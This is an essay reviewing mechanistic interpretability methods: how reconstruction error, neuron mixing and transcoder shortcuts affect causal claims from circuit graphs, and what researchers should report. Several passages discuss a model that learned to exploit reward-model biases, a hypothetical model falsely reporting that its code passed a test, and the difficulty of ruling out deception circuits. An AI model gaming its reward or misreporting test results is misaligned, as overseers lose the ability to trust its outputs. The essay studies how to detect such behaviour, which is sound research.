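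Arora and colleagues repeated the test of subject–verb agreement on Llama 3.1 8B. They used four kinds of sentence, with 300 pairs of prompts to find each circuit and 40 others to test it. They ranked the nodes by their estimated effect, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set the rest to their average values. Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, but somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

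RelP, a better way of estimating effects, closed the remaining gap. It needs one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients needed ten in this setup and can be inaccurate in deep models. RelP freezes attention patterns and normalisation denominators, as attribution graphs do, and linearises part of each MLP. It also corrects for double counting. Llama's neurons multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, such as 2x and 3x. At x = 1 the product is 6 but the gradient is 12, so multiplying the input by the gradient gives twice the right answer. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product. With this method, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

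The SAE circuits had an advantage in this comparison because they could include error nodes, each of which counts as one node however much it contains. Neurons still matched them. However, agreement is an easy task with short prompts, and the node count is a poor guide to how readable the connections are. When Arora and colleagues tested edges among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness.

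They also traced questions about state capitals, including one that requires going from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Automatic tracing found 257 important neurons, and they selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. The interventions are convincing, but the hand-picked diagram omits over 90% of the traced neurons.

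Omitted neurons can be missing common causes, just as reconstruction error can. Llama 3.1 8B has more than 450,000 neurons at each token position, and any readable graph will leave out nearly all of them. Their advantage over reconstruction error is that they are separate variables, so a researcher who suspects that two edges share a missing cause can search the omitted neurons, restore one and trace its inputs.

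### How much neurons mix concepts

A neuron graph is harder to read if each neuron represents several concepts. Suppose two neurons have activations p + q and p − q, where p and q are the strengths of two concepts. A later node adds the two activations, so its value is 2p and q has no effect on it. If p is 1 and q is 3, the neuron graph has edges of 4 and −2. They add up to the correct value, 2, but both neurons respond to q, so a reader may conclude that q matters. A dictionary with separate features for p and q would also give an exact graph, but with an edge of 2 from p and none from q, so the reader could see that only p matters.

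A public dispute began in late 2026 over whether real neurons are this mixed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that the main early examples of mixed neurons were misread. In his account, a neuron often starts by detecting one pattern and then adds related ones, such as a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain the original pattern, so the neuron looks arbitrary to anyone who hasn't seen how it developed.

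Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. By contrast, in 2023 Bricken and colleagues' raters could form no hypothesis about the median neuron of a small model. Cammarata warns that his estimate depends on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one job.

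The essay drew strong criticism as well as praise. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center was also sceptical, and estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is easier to assess. It reports experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLPs, called experts, for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy. The paper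 acknowledges that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

Dropping the weak neurons creates an error again, equal to the sum of their outputs. This error has a small effect on the loss on average, but it can still have large effects on particular features, as a dictionary's error can. Researchers who want a graph with few active neurons therefore face the same tradeoff between size and completeness as those who use dictionaries.

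It may also become a harder choice in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many per token, and that number matters more than the share to someone reading a circuit graph.

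*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines what neurons output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the token "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

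This result is directly relevant to single-prompt graphs, where a neuron can be labeled correctly on each prompt even if its meaning changes between prompts. The example with p and q is misleading only when both concepts are present at once. At a rate of 1%, a circuit the size of the Texas one would contain two or three neurons with this problem, if the sampled cases are typical. A graph for a whole task is more vulnerable, because averaging over prompts can combine a neuron's different roles.

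In their second article, Shone and Dunlap found that readable neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Learned directions can evidently combine information that is spread across individual neurons.

### Decomposing weights and training sparse models

Researchers can also divide a model's weights instead of its activations. They write a weight matrix W as a sum of simpler matrices, each meant to carry out one piece of the computation, and look for a division in which only a few pieces matter on any given prompt. If the pieces add up to W, their outputs on any input add up to W's output, so this step has no reconstruction error.

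An error can return when a researcher drops pieces that seem unimportant. Suppose the matrix W doubles the first coordinate and triples the second, and each operation is a separate piece. On the input (1, 0), the tripling piece contributes nothing, so leaving it out is safe. On (1, 0.1), it contributes 0.3, so leaving it out creates an error of that size. As with neurons, the researcher can see exactly what they dropped. Finding a good way to divide a large model into pieces is a harder problem, because any matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways.

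Another approach is to train the model so that most of its weights are zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, and an edge in the graph can be an actual weight. No dictionary is needed if the neurons are readable. But the restriction makes training harder, and the result is a new model, so studying it doesn't directly explain why an existing model behaved as it did. The bridging loss that Hu and colleagues use comes from attempts to link sparse models to ordinary dense ones. These links are approximate, so they bring back some reconstruction error.

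Arora and colleagues suggest that ordinary models may be becoming more suitable for neuron circuits, because mixture-of-experts designs use only part of the network on each token. Anthropic's interpretability team was one of the groups that did most to develop dictionaries, but Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully decomposing models is no longer the team's main focus and that it now gives priority to work that could help safety sooner.

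### Explaining an adapted model

Transcoder adapters avoid error nodes in a different way, by changing which model the graph explains. Hu and colleagues wanted to know what changes when a model is trained to write out long chains of reasoning. They used two pairs of models, each with a base model and a reasoning model derived from it. For each pair, they built a replacement that has the reasoning model's attention layers and the base model's MLPs, with an adapter beside every MLP:

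MLP output = base MLP's output + adapter's output

The adapter only has to model the change that fine-tuning made, which is much easier than modeling a whole MLP. It has 0.1 to 10 active features per token, whereas typical dictionaries that reconstruct everything have 20 to 200. On the larger pair of models, the replacement almost matched the reasoning model's accuracy on mathematics and science questions, and it stayed coherent over thousands of tokens.

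The replacement still differs from the reasoning model, so a graph that accounts for text written by the reasoning model would need error nodes for the difference. Hu and colleagues avoid them by letting the replacement write the text and then tracing the replacement's computation. This leaves no error because the adapter's features are real parts of the model that produced the answer. The explanation is exact, but it is an explanation of a model similar to the reasoning model.

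Their main graph shows why the replacement writes "Wait" after reaching the correct answer to a math problem. The largest contributions come from adapter features that promote hesitation words. These features depend on a few others that are active on the prompt's formatting, and otherwise mainly on the token embeddings. The graph has no adapter features for checking the answer, so fine-tuning doesn't seem to have added a verification step that triggers "Wait".

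But the edges pass through the base model's MLPs, and the graph doesn't show what those MLPs compute. If they already check answers or track uncertainty, that computation is hidden inside an edge. Like cilia damage in the smoking example, the base MLPs are omitted mediators, so leaving them out doesn't make a causal claim false. Without them, though, the graph doesn't show whether anything in the model's computation indicated that its answer might be wrong, which is the question most people would ask about this graph.

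To test the circuit, Hu and colleagues removed about 5,600 of the adapter's 229,000 features, all connected with hesitation or prompt formatting. The rate of "wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens, and responses became about half as long. Accuracy was unchanged on three of the four question sets and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth.

An exact account of the replacement is useful mainly if it also holds for the reasoning model. The researchers tested this by subtracting the same features from the reasoning model itself, at half strength because full strength made it incoherent. Its responses also became shorter, with a somewhat larger loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that the two models share the mechanism, though perhaps not its precise size.

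### Exact reconstruction with the wrong steps

A dictionary with no error could still produce a graph that describes the wrong mechanism. *Methodological disaster zone*, an essay on SAEs, points out that perfect reconstruction at a fixed level of sparsity does not determine a unique set of features. For example, a dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs the activation (3, 2) exactly, with feature activations of 3 and 2. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) also does so, with feature activations of 1 and 2. If a later node reads the first coordinate, its value is 3, and the first dictionary gives edges of 3 and 0 while the second gives edges of 1 and 2. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so we can't use that error to choose between their graphs.

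Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) have a more specific problem, because their training can reward them for skipping steps that the model takes. A network with two MLP layers is enough to show this. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each +1 or −1, and it decides whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer computes

e = max(0, a − b − 1) and f = max(0, b − a − 1)

g = max(0, c − d − 1) and h = max(0, d − c − 1)

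and the second layer computes

i = max(0, e + f + g + h − 1)

If both pairs differ, one of e and f is 1 and one of g and h is 1, so i is 1. Otherwise i is 0. The first layer compares the values in each pair, and the second combines the results.

A CLT trained on the 16 possible inputs reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features ever activated. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them detected the four inputs for which the answer is 1 and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network used the intermediate results, as the network does.

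Both kinds of transcoder have zero error here, so error nodes can't reveal the difference, but an intervention can. Take a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, so that e and g are both 1. If we set e to 0 after the first layer has run, the network's answer changes from 1 to 0. In the CLT, the features that write the answer have already read a, b, c and d, so the answer stays at 1. The CLT's graph is missing the network's arrow from e to i.

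The training penalty favours such shortcuts because it rises only slightly when an active feature writes to additional layers. In Anthropic's version, the penalty depends on the length of all the feature's output vectors joined end to end. Four vectors of length 1 have a joint length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features that each wrote one of these vectors at the same activation would incur a penalty based on a total length of 4. When a CLT can predict a later layer from features that are already active, training does little to make it learn the intermediate features.

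Real models show signs of this. A CLT trained on GPT-2 small had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in its later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the top prediction in CLT graphs came from the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions were spread fairly evenly across the layers.

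The two kinds of graph can also give different explanations of the same answer. Gemma-2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence, and predicts "sell" at the end of a list of verbs. The per-layer graph attributes this partly to a feature for lists of present-tense verbs. That feature was active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing it made the model predict "selling" instead. The CLT graph has no corresponding feature, so the answer looks like pure memorisation. No one knows the true circuit, so the per-layer transcoders may have added a step the model doesn't need. The "selling" result makes this less likely, since the feature clearly affects the form of the verb.

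One commenter on these results thought the licence example might show only that this CLT had missed a feature. The researchers replied that the penalty encourages CLTs to miss middle-layer features, though they agreed that they needed more cases. Another commenter had tried the fix the researchers considered most promising, which is to penalise each layer's output vector separately. In CLTs for Qwen 3, it made little difference to how active features were distributed across the layers.

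A more basic objection was that a single layer could compute the toy function, so the CLT's route may not matter. One commenter said skipped steps mattered only if they caused wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy CLT on values other than +1 and −1. For example, with a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the network outputs 1 even though c and d are the same. A lookup table learned from the original 16 inputs would not necessarily do the same. The researchers welcomed the test but wanted a stricter standard, since two methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers and still work differently.

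A causal graph should meet the stricter standard because each edge is a prediction about an intervention, and an intervention can put a network into a state that none of its inputs would produce. For example, no choice of a, b, c and d makes e equal to 0 when a is 1 and b is −1. A CLT could therefore match the network on every possible input and still be wrong about the effect of changing e.

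## Judging how much error a causal claim can tolerate

How much reconstruction error is acceptable depends on what the researcher wants to conclude from the graph. A graph with a lot of error can still support some conclusions, and eliminating the error does not guarantee that the graph is correct.

Nobody seems to have proposed a general limit. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend FVU and several other measures of completeness but set no threshold for any of them. They warn that thresholds "may lack theoretical grounding" and that researchers will have to calibrate them empirically.

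Individual studies choose their own limits. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses a faithfulness threshold of 85% to compare circuits in an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one. On one task, circuits of 128 edges had a faithfulness of 0.13 in the ordinary model and −0.09 in the adversarially trained one, where a negative score means the circuit did worse than a fully corrupted baseline. That was the ordinary model's largest lead at any circuit size, but both circuits were far below 85%. As the title suggests, the outcome of such a comparison can depend on the threshold.

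### Claims that a feature contributes

Suppose a model's score for its answer is 10, of which a feature contributes 1 and reconstruction errors contribute 9. The graph explains very little of the answer. But if a researcher sets the feature to zero, leaves the errors unchanged and sees the score fall to 9, the feature did contribute. Later findings about the errors can't change this, because the edit was the only difference between the two runs.

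In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the companion to Ameisen and colleagues' paper, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that had learned to exploit biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One of these biases favours following a requested poem with a second poem about the first. Suppressing the features for reward-model biases reduced the probability that the model would start such an addition from about 48% to about 12%. This is good evidence that the features contribute to this behaviour, however much of the graph consists of error nodes.

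A causal claim covers only the conditions under which it was tested. The position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that an intervention which changes how often a model refuses does not identify *the* refusal mechanism or show that the same edit would work on new jailbreaks. One way to make the scope explicit is to report what Barez and colleagues call behavioural coverage, the share of prompts on which the intervention has at least a chosen minimum effect. If removing a feature lowers the score by 0.5 or more on 60 of 100 prompts, its coverage at that minimum is 60%.

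The claim must also be able to fail the test. Constrained patching holds the MLP outputs fixed within the edited range of layers, so features there are certain to show the direct effects that the graph predicts. The procedure does not guarantee the effects on the model's output, and Lindsey and colleagues give these the most weight.

### Claims about the main cause

The same reward-model study shows that features can contribute to an answer without being its main cause. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", in line with a bias it had learned. Suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". But the graph had stronger paths to "chocolate" that did not depend on those features, including some from features for herbs.

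An edit can change an answer without removing its largest cause. If "chocolate" leads the second-ranked answer by 1 point, removing a feature that contributes 2 points to that lead changes the answer, even if another feature contributes 10.

When a researcher ranks causes by their shares of influence, the error's share limits what the ranking can establish. Suppose feature F supplies 45% of the input to an output, feature G supplies 15%, and error nodes supply 40%. F's measured share is three times G's, but the dictionary may have set G's activation too low and left the rest in the error. If the whole error belonged to G, G's share would be 55%, more than F's.

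Now suppose F's share is 55%, G's is 25% and the error's is 20%. Even if the whole error belonged to G, G would reach only 45%, so F would still rank first. F stays first if its lead over the next-largest feature is larger than the error's share. Under the same condition, a missing concept with no feature of its own can't outrank F either, because F's share must then also be larger than the error's.

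This is a demanding standard for existing graphs. On the telephone prompt described earlier, Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder and could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt's tokens. The other 39% came from error nodes. The model computed those errors from the prompt too, so their influence also comes from some of the tokens. To name one token as the main source, a researcher would need it to lead the next by more than 39 percentage points. If only two tokens shared the 61%, the leading one would need more than 50%. With per-layer transcoders, the tokens accounted for 37% and the errors for 63%, so no token could have a large enough lead.

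Even this rule can fail, because contributions within an error may cancel out. An error vector might contain one concept that adds 5 to the output and another that subtracts 5. The error node's edge would then be zero, even though either concept might matter more than any named feature.

Claims about a whole circuit are easier to support than claims about one of its features. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour. Even at 60%, the circuit explains more of the variance than everything outside it. But a single feature that accounts for 25% might be less important than something in the unexplained 40%.

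### Claims that nothing else is involved

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for some use. Someone writing one might want to use a circuit graph to argue that no deceptive feature contributed to a model's answer, a claim that can tolerate almost no error.

Suppose a model reports that its code passed a test whenever a certain score is above zero. Named features contribute +5 and −5.1 to the score, and the reconstruction error contributes +0.2, so the score is 0.1 and the model reports a pass. A graph that includes only the named features accounts for about 98% of the absolute influence (10.1 of 10.3 units), but without the error the score would be −0.1 and the model would not have reported a pass.

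Average reconstruction scores are even less reassuring about rare features. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000 and, when active, adds a squared length equal to the activations' average squared deviation from their mean. If the dictionary leaves the feature out, the FVU rises by about 1/10,000, for example from 0.1 to 0.1001. This change would be too small to notice, even if the feature controlled the model's behaviour whenever it was active.

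Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that announces it found no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computation. A simple calculation shows how little this search would establish. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that such a circuit existed, and that it was equally likely to be anywhere in the computation. The search would miss an existing circuit 70% of the time, so after finding nothing, the chance that one exists is

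(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 0.072

The search lowered the probability from 10% to about 7%. Examining 95% of the computation would have lowered it to about 0.6%.

These probabilities are invented, and the assumption that the circuit could be anywhere is probably generous, because dictionaries tend to do worse on unusual text, as they did on the disguised request for malware, and a model might behave deceptively only in unusual situations. Lindsey and colleagues similarly think that searching a model with their own methods and finding no problem would justify only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

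Their study of poetry gives a more ordinary example of the same difficulty. They found features for a planned rhyming word in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

One ambitious proposal is to list every feature in a model and check whether each is safe. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that this proposal depends on a strong version of the idea that features make up a model's computation. According to the essay, the strong versions are probably false, while many of the weaker ones are probably true. The proposal also relies on feature labels, and Barez and colleagues point out that a feature with a harmless description may still contribute to deception.

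One recommendation is to state exactly what the search covered. For example, a team could report that it found no deception circuit among the nodes and edges with the top 10% of attribution scores. It could also replace the reconstruction errors with errors from harmless prompts and check whether the model's answer changes. If the answer stays the same, that is some evidence that it did not depend on anything specific to the original errors, but a deceptive mechanism might still have been active alongside another mechanism that produced the same answer.

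### Robustness values for regression edges

Edges fitted to recorded activations, like those in CircuitLasso, can have omitted-variable bias. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an omitted variable would have to be to overturn such an estimate. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) introduced a measure of this strength called the robustness value.

It depends on the partial R² of the cause with the effect. This is the share of the effect's variance that the cause explains, out of the variance that remains after the regression has accounted for any control variables. Let

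c = R² / (1 − R²)

The robustness value is then

RV = ½(√(c² + 4c) − c)

An omitted variable that explains this share of the remaining variance in both the cause and the effect is strong enough to reduce the estimate to zero. One that explains a smaller share of both is not. If the partial R² is 0.2, c is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and

RV = ½(√(0.0625 + 1) − 0.25) ≈ 0.39

An omitted variable would have to explain about 39% of the remaining variance in both the cause and the effect to reduce the estimate to zero.

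The formula comes from the size of the bias, which Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, in *sensemakr*, a tutorial for their software, write in terms of two shares. Let p be the share of the cause's remaining variance that the omitted variable explains. Let q be its share of the effect's remaining variance once the regression has accounted for the cause as well. The bias can be as large as the whole estimate when

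qp / (1 − p) = c

Setting p and q to the same value r gives r²/(1 − r) = c, and the positive solution for r is the robustness value. But p and q can differ. If an omitted variable explains all of the effect's remaining variance (q = 1), it needs to explain only 20% of the cause's variance to erase the estimate in this example.

Here too, the tolerance depends on the claim. An omitted variable that explains about 22% of both remaining variances could cut the estimate in half. The regression is therefore stronger evidence that an effect exists than of how large it is.

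The tutorial's main example is a survey of refugees from Darfur, used to study whether physical injury during attacks on their villages changed their attitudes to peace. The researcher can't measure an influence that the survey missed, so they have to judge how strong it could plausibly be, perhaps by comparing it with a measured variable such as gender.

In a network, the researcher can go further by recording the reconstruction error and measuring p and q directly. Take the earlier example of a false edge, in which A = 2f + 3e and B = 4e. A has no effect on B, but a regression of B on A has a slope of 12/13 and an R² of 9/13, so c is 2.25 and the robustness value is 75%. The error e explains 9/13 (about 69%) of the variance of A and all of the variance in B that remains after accounting for A. With p = 9/13 and q = 1, the left side of the bias equation is also 2.25, so the error is strong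 enough to account for the whole edge, even though a robustness value of 75% would look very secure in a survey.

The method also works when the omitted variable is a vector or acts nonlinearly. Cinelli and colleagues show that several omitted variables together can cause no more bias than a single one with the same p and q. A researcher can therefore treat the whole error vector at a layer as one omitted variable and measure how much it explains in total.

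However, the measurements become less useful when the regression includes many features from the same layer as the error. If the regression for B also controls for f, all of A's remaining variance comes from e. Then p is 1, so the bias equation divides by zero and the possible bias is unlimited. This is the lack of overlap described earlier, and solving it requires an intervention. The researcher also has to know that the error does not mediate between the cause and the effect.

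Robustness values don't apply directly to the edges of attribution graphs. Researchers calculate these edges for one prompt without fitting a line to data, so there is no remaining variance for an omitted variable to explain. A gradient edge can still mispredict the effect of an intervention, and Barez and colleagues suggest measuring this error as the average absolute difference between predicted and observed effects. If a graph predicts effects of 3 and 1, and interventions produce 2 and 1.5, the average absolute difference is 0.75.

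Li proved a condition that guarantees a correct prediction of whether a TopK SAE will select a feature after an edit. The feature's predicted distance from the cutoff after the edit must exceed the largest possible error in its own score plus the largest possible error in the score of any competitor across the cutoff. For example, if a feature's predicted score is 0.5 above the cutoff and each predicted score could be wrong by at most 0.2, the feature will certainly be selected, because 0.5 is more than 0.2 + 0.2. The bound on each error grows with the square of the edit's size, so the condition is much easier to meet for small edits.

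### Stating the assumptions

Calculating a tolerance requires knowing which assumptions a claim depends on, and interpretability papers often leave these unstated. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, a position paper from May 2026, call them identification assumptions, meaning the conditions under which the evidence supports a particular causal claim. For SAEs, they list four:

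- The dictionary recovers the model's own features, not an arbitrary alternative set.
- The features do not divide into simpler ones.
- Each feature represents a single concept.
- The dictionary captures every feature that is causally relevant.

The last assumption, feature completeness, is close to causal sufficiency, and any reconstruction error that affects the behaviour violates it. A paper that uses an SAE can therefore rarely claim that the assumption holds exactly, but it can report how large the violation is and whether the conclusion still holds despite it.

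Lin and Liu argue that researchers often report a good score, such as high faithfulness, where they should state an assumption. A large patching effect, for instance, does not show that the effect passed only through the proposed pathway. Two people classified 30 papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions. They judged that 19 to 26 of the papers used a score in place of an assumption, depending on the rule for resolving disagreements. Under the stricter rule, the count included all six SAE papers but only two of the seven on activation patching.

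The finding of 0 out of 30 is weaker than it sounds because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could not tell whether a paper had such a section in its main text. In a smaller audit, one person searched the main texts of ten papers, chosen deliberately instead of at random, and also found no dedicated section, though six of the papers partly discussed their assumptions.

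Agreement in the larger audit was also low. The coders agreed in 57% of cases on whether papers disclosed their assumptions, and Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They often disagreed about whether an informal remark on limitations counted as partial disclosure. Lin and Liu reasonably take this as a further reason for explicit statements, but the low agreement also makes their counts unreliable. They acknowledge that the audit cannot estimate how common the problem is in the whole field.

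Their proposal does not depend on the exact counts. Under it, every paper should state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, what kind of evidence identifies the cause. The main text should list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe each one. For each core assumption, the paper should provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what result would count against it. It should also explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

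Lin and Liu concede that such sections could become boilerplate and ask reviewers to distinguish real tests from routine statements. Reconstruction error is a good place to start, since anyone with the model and the dictionary can measure it. But the proposal does not specify how much error is acceptable, so authors would still have to justify the amount they accept for each claim.

### What to report with a circuit graph

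Readers also need to know how often the method fails. Lindsey and colleagues say their attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples in their paper come from that quarter, and even these graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The examples are good evidence that certain mechanisms exist, but they can't show how common those mechanisms are or how well the method would work on a new prompt.

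Scores from a separate, unselected set of prompts help with this. For example, Der and colleagues calculated completeness and replacement scores for the unpruned graphs of 300 conversations held out from training, 100 at each of three lengths.

A circuit graph should come with at least the following information:

- the exact claim, including whether it concerns a contribution, a ranking of causes or the absence of other causes, and which prompts it covers
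- the FVU on those prompts as well as on ordinary text, with the scaling of the activations and any excluded tokens
- the completeness and replacement scores before and after pruning, and the largest edges from error nodes into the nodes that the claim mentions
- how the researcher estimated the edges and, for regression edges, the robustness value and the measured values of p and q for the error
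- whether each intervention kept, recomputed or dropped the error at the edited layer and at later layers, and whether the dictionary selected its features again
- the predicted and observed sizes of the effects, along with the effects of similar edits to randomly chosen features
- how many prompts the researcher tried, how many produced a useful graph and how the researcher chose the examples
- for a claim that something is absent, which parts of the model the search covered and how likely it was to find the thing if it existed
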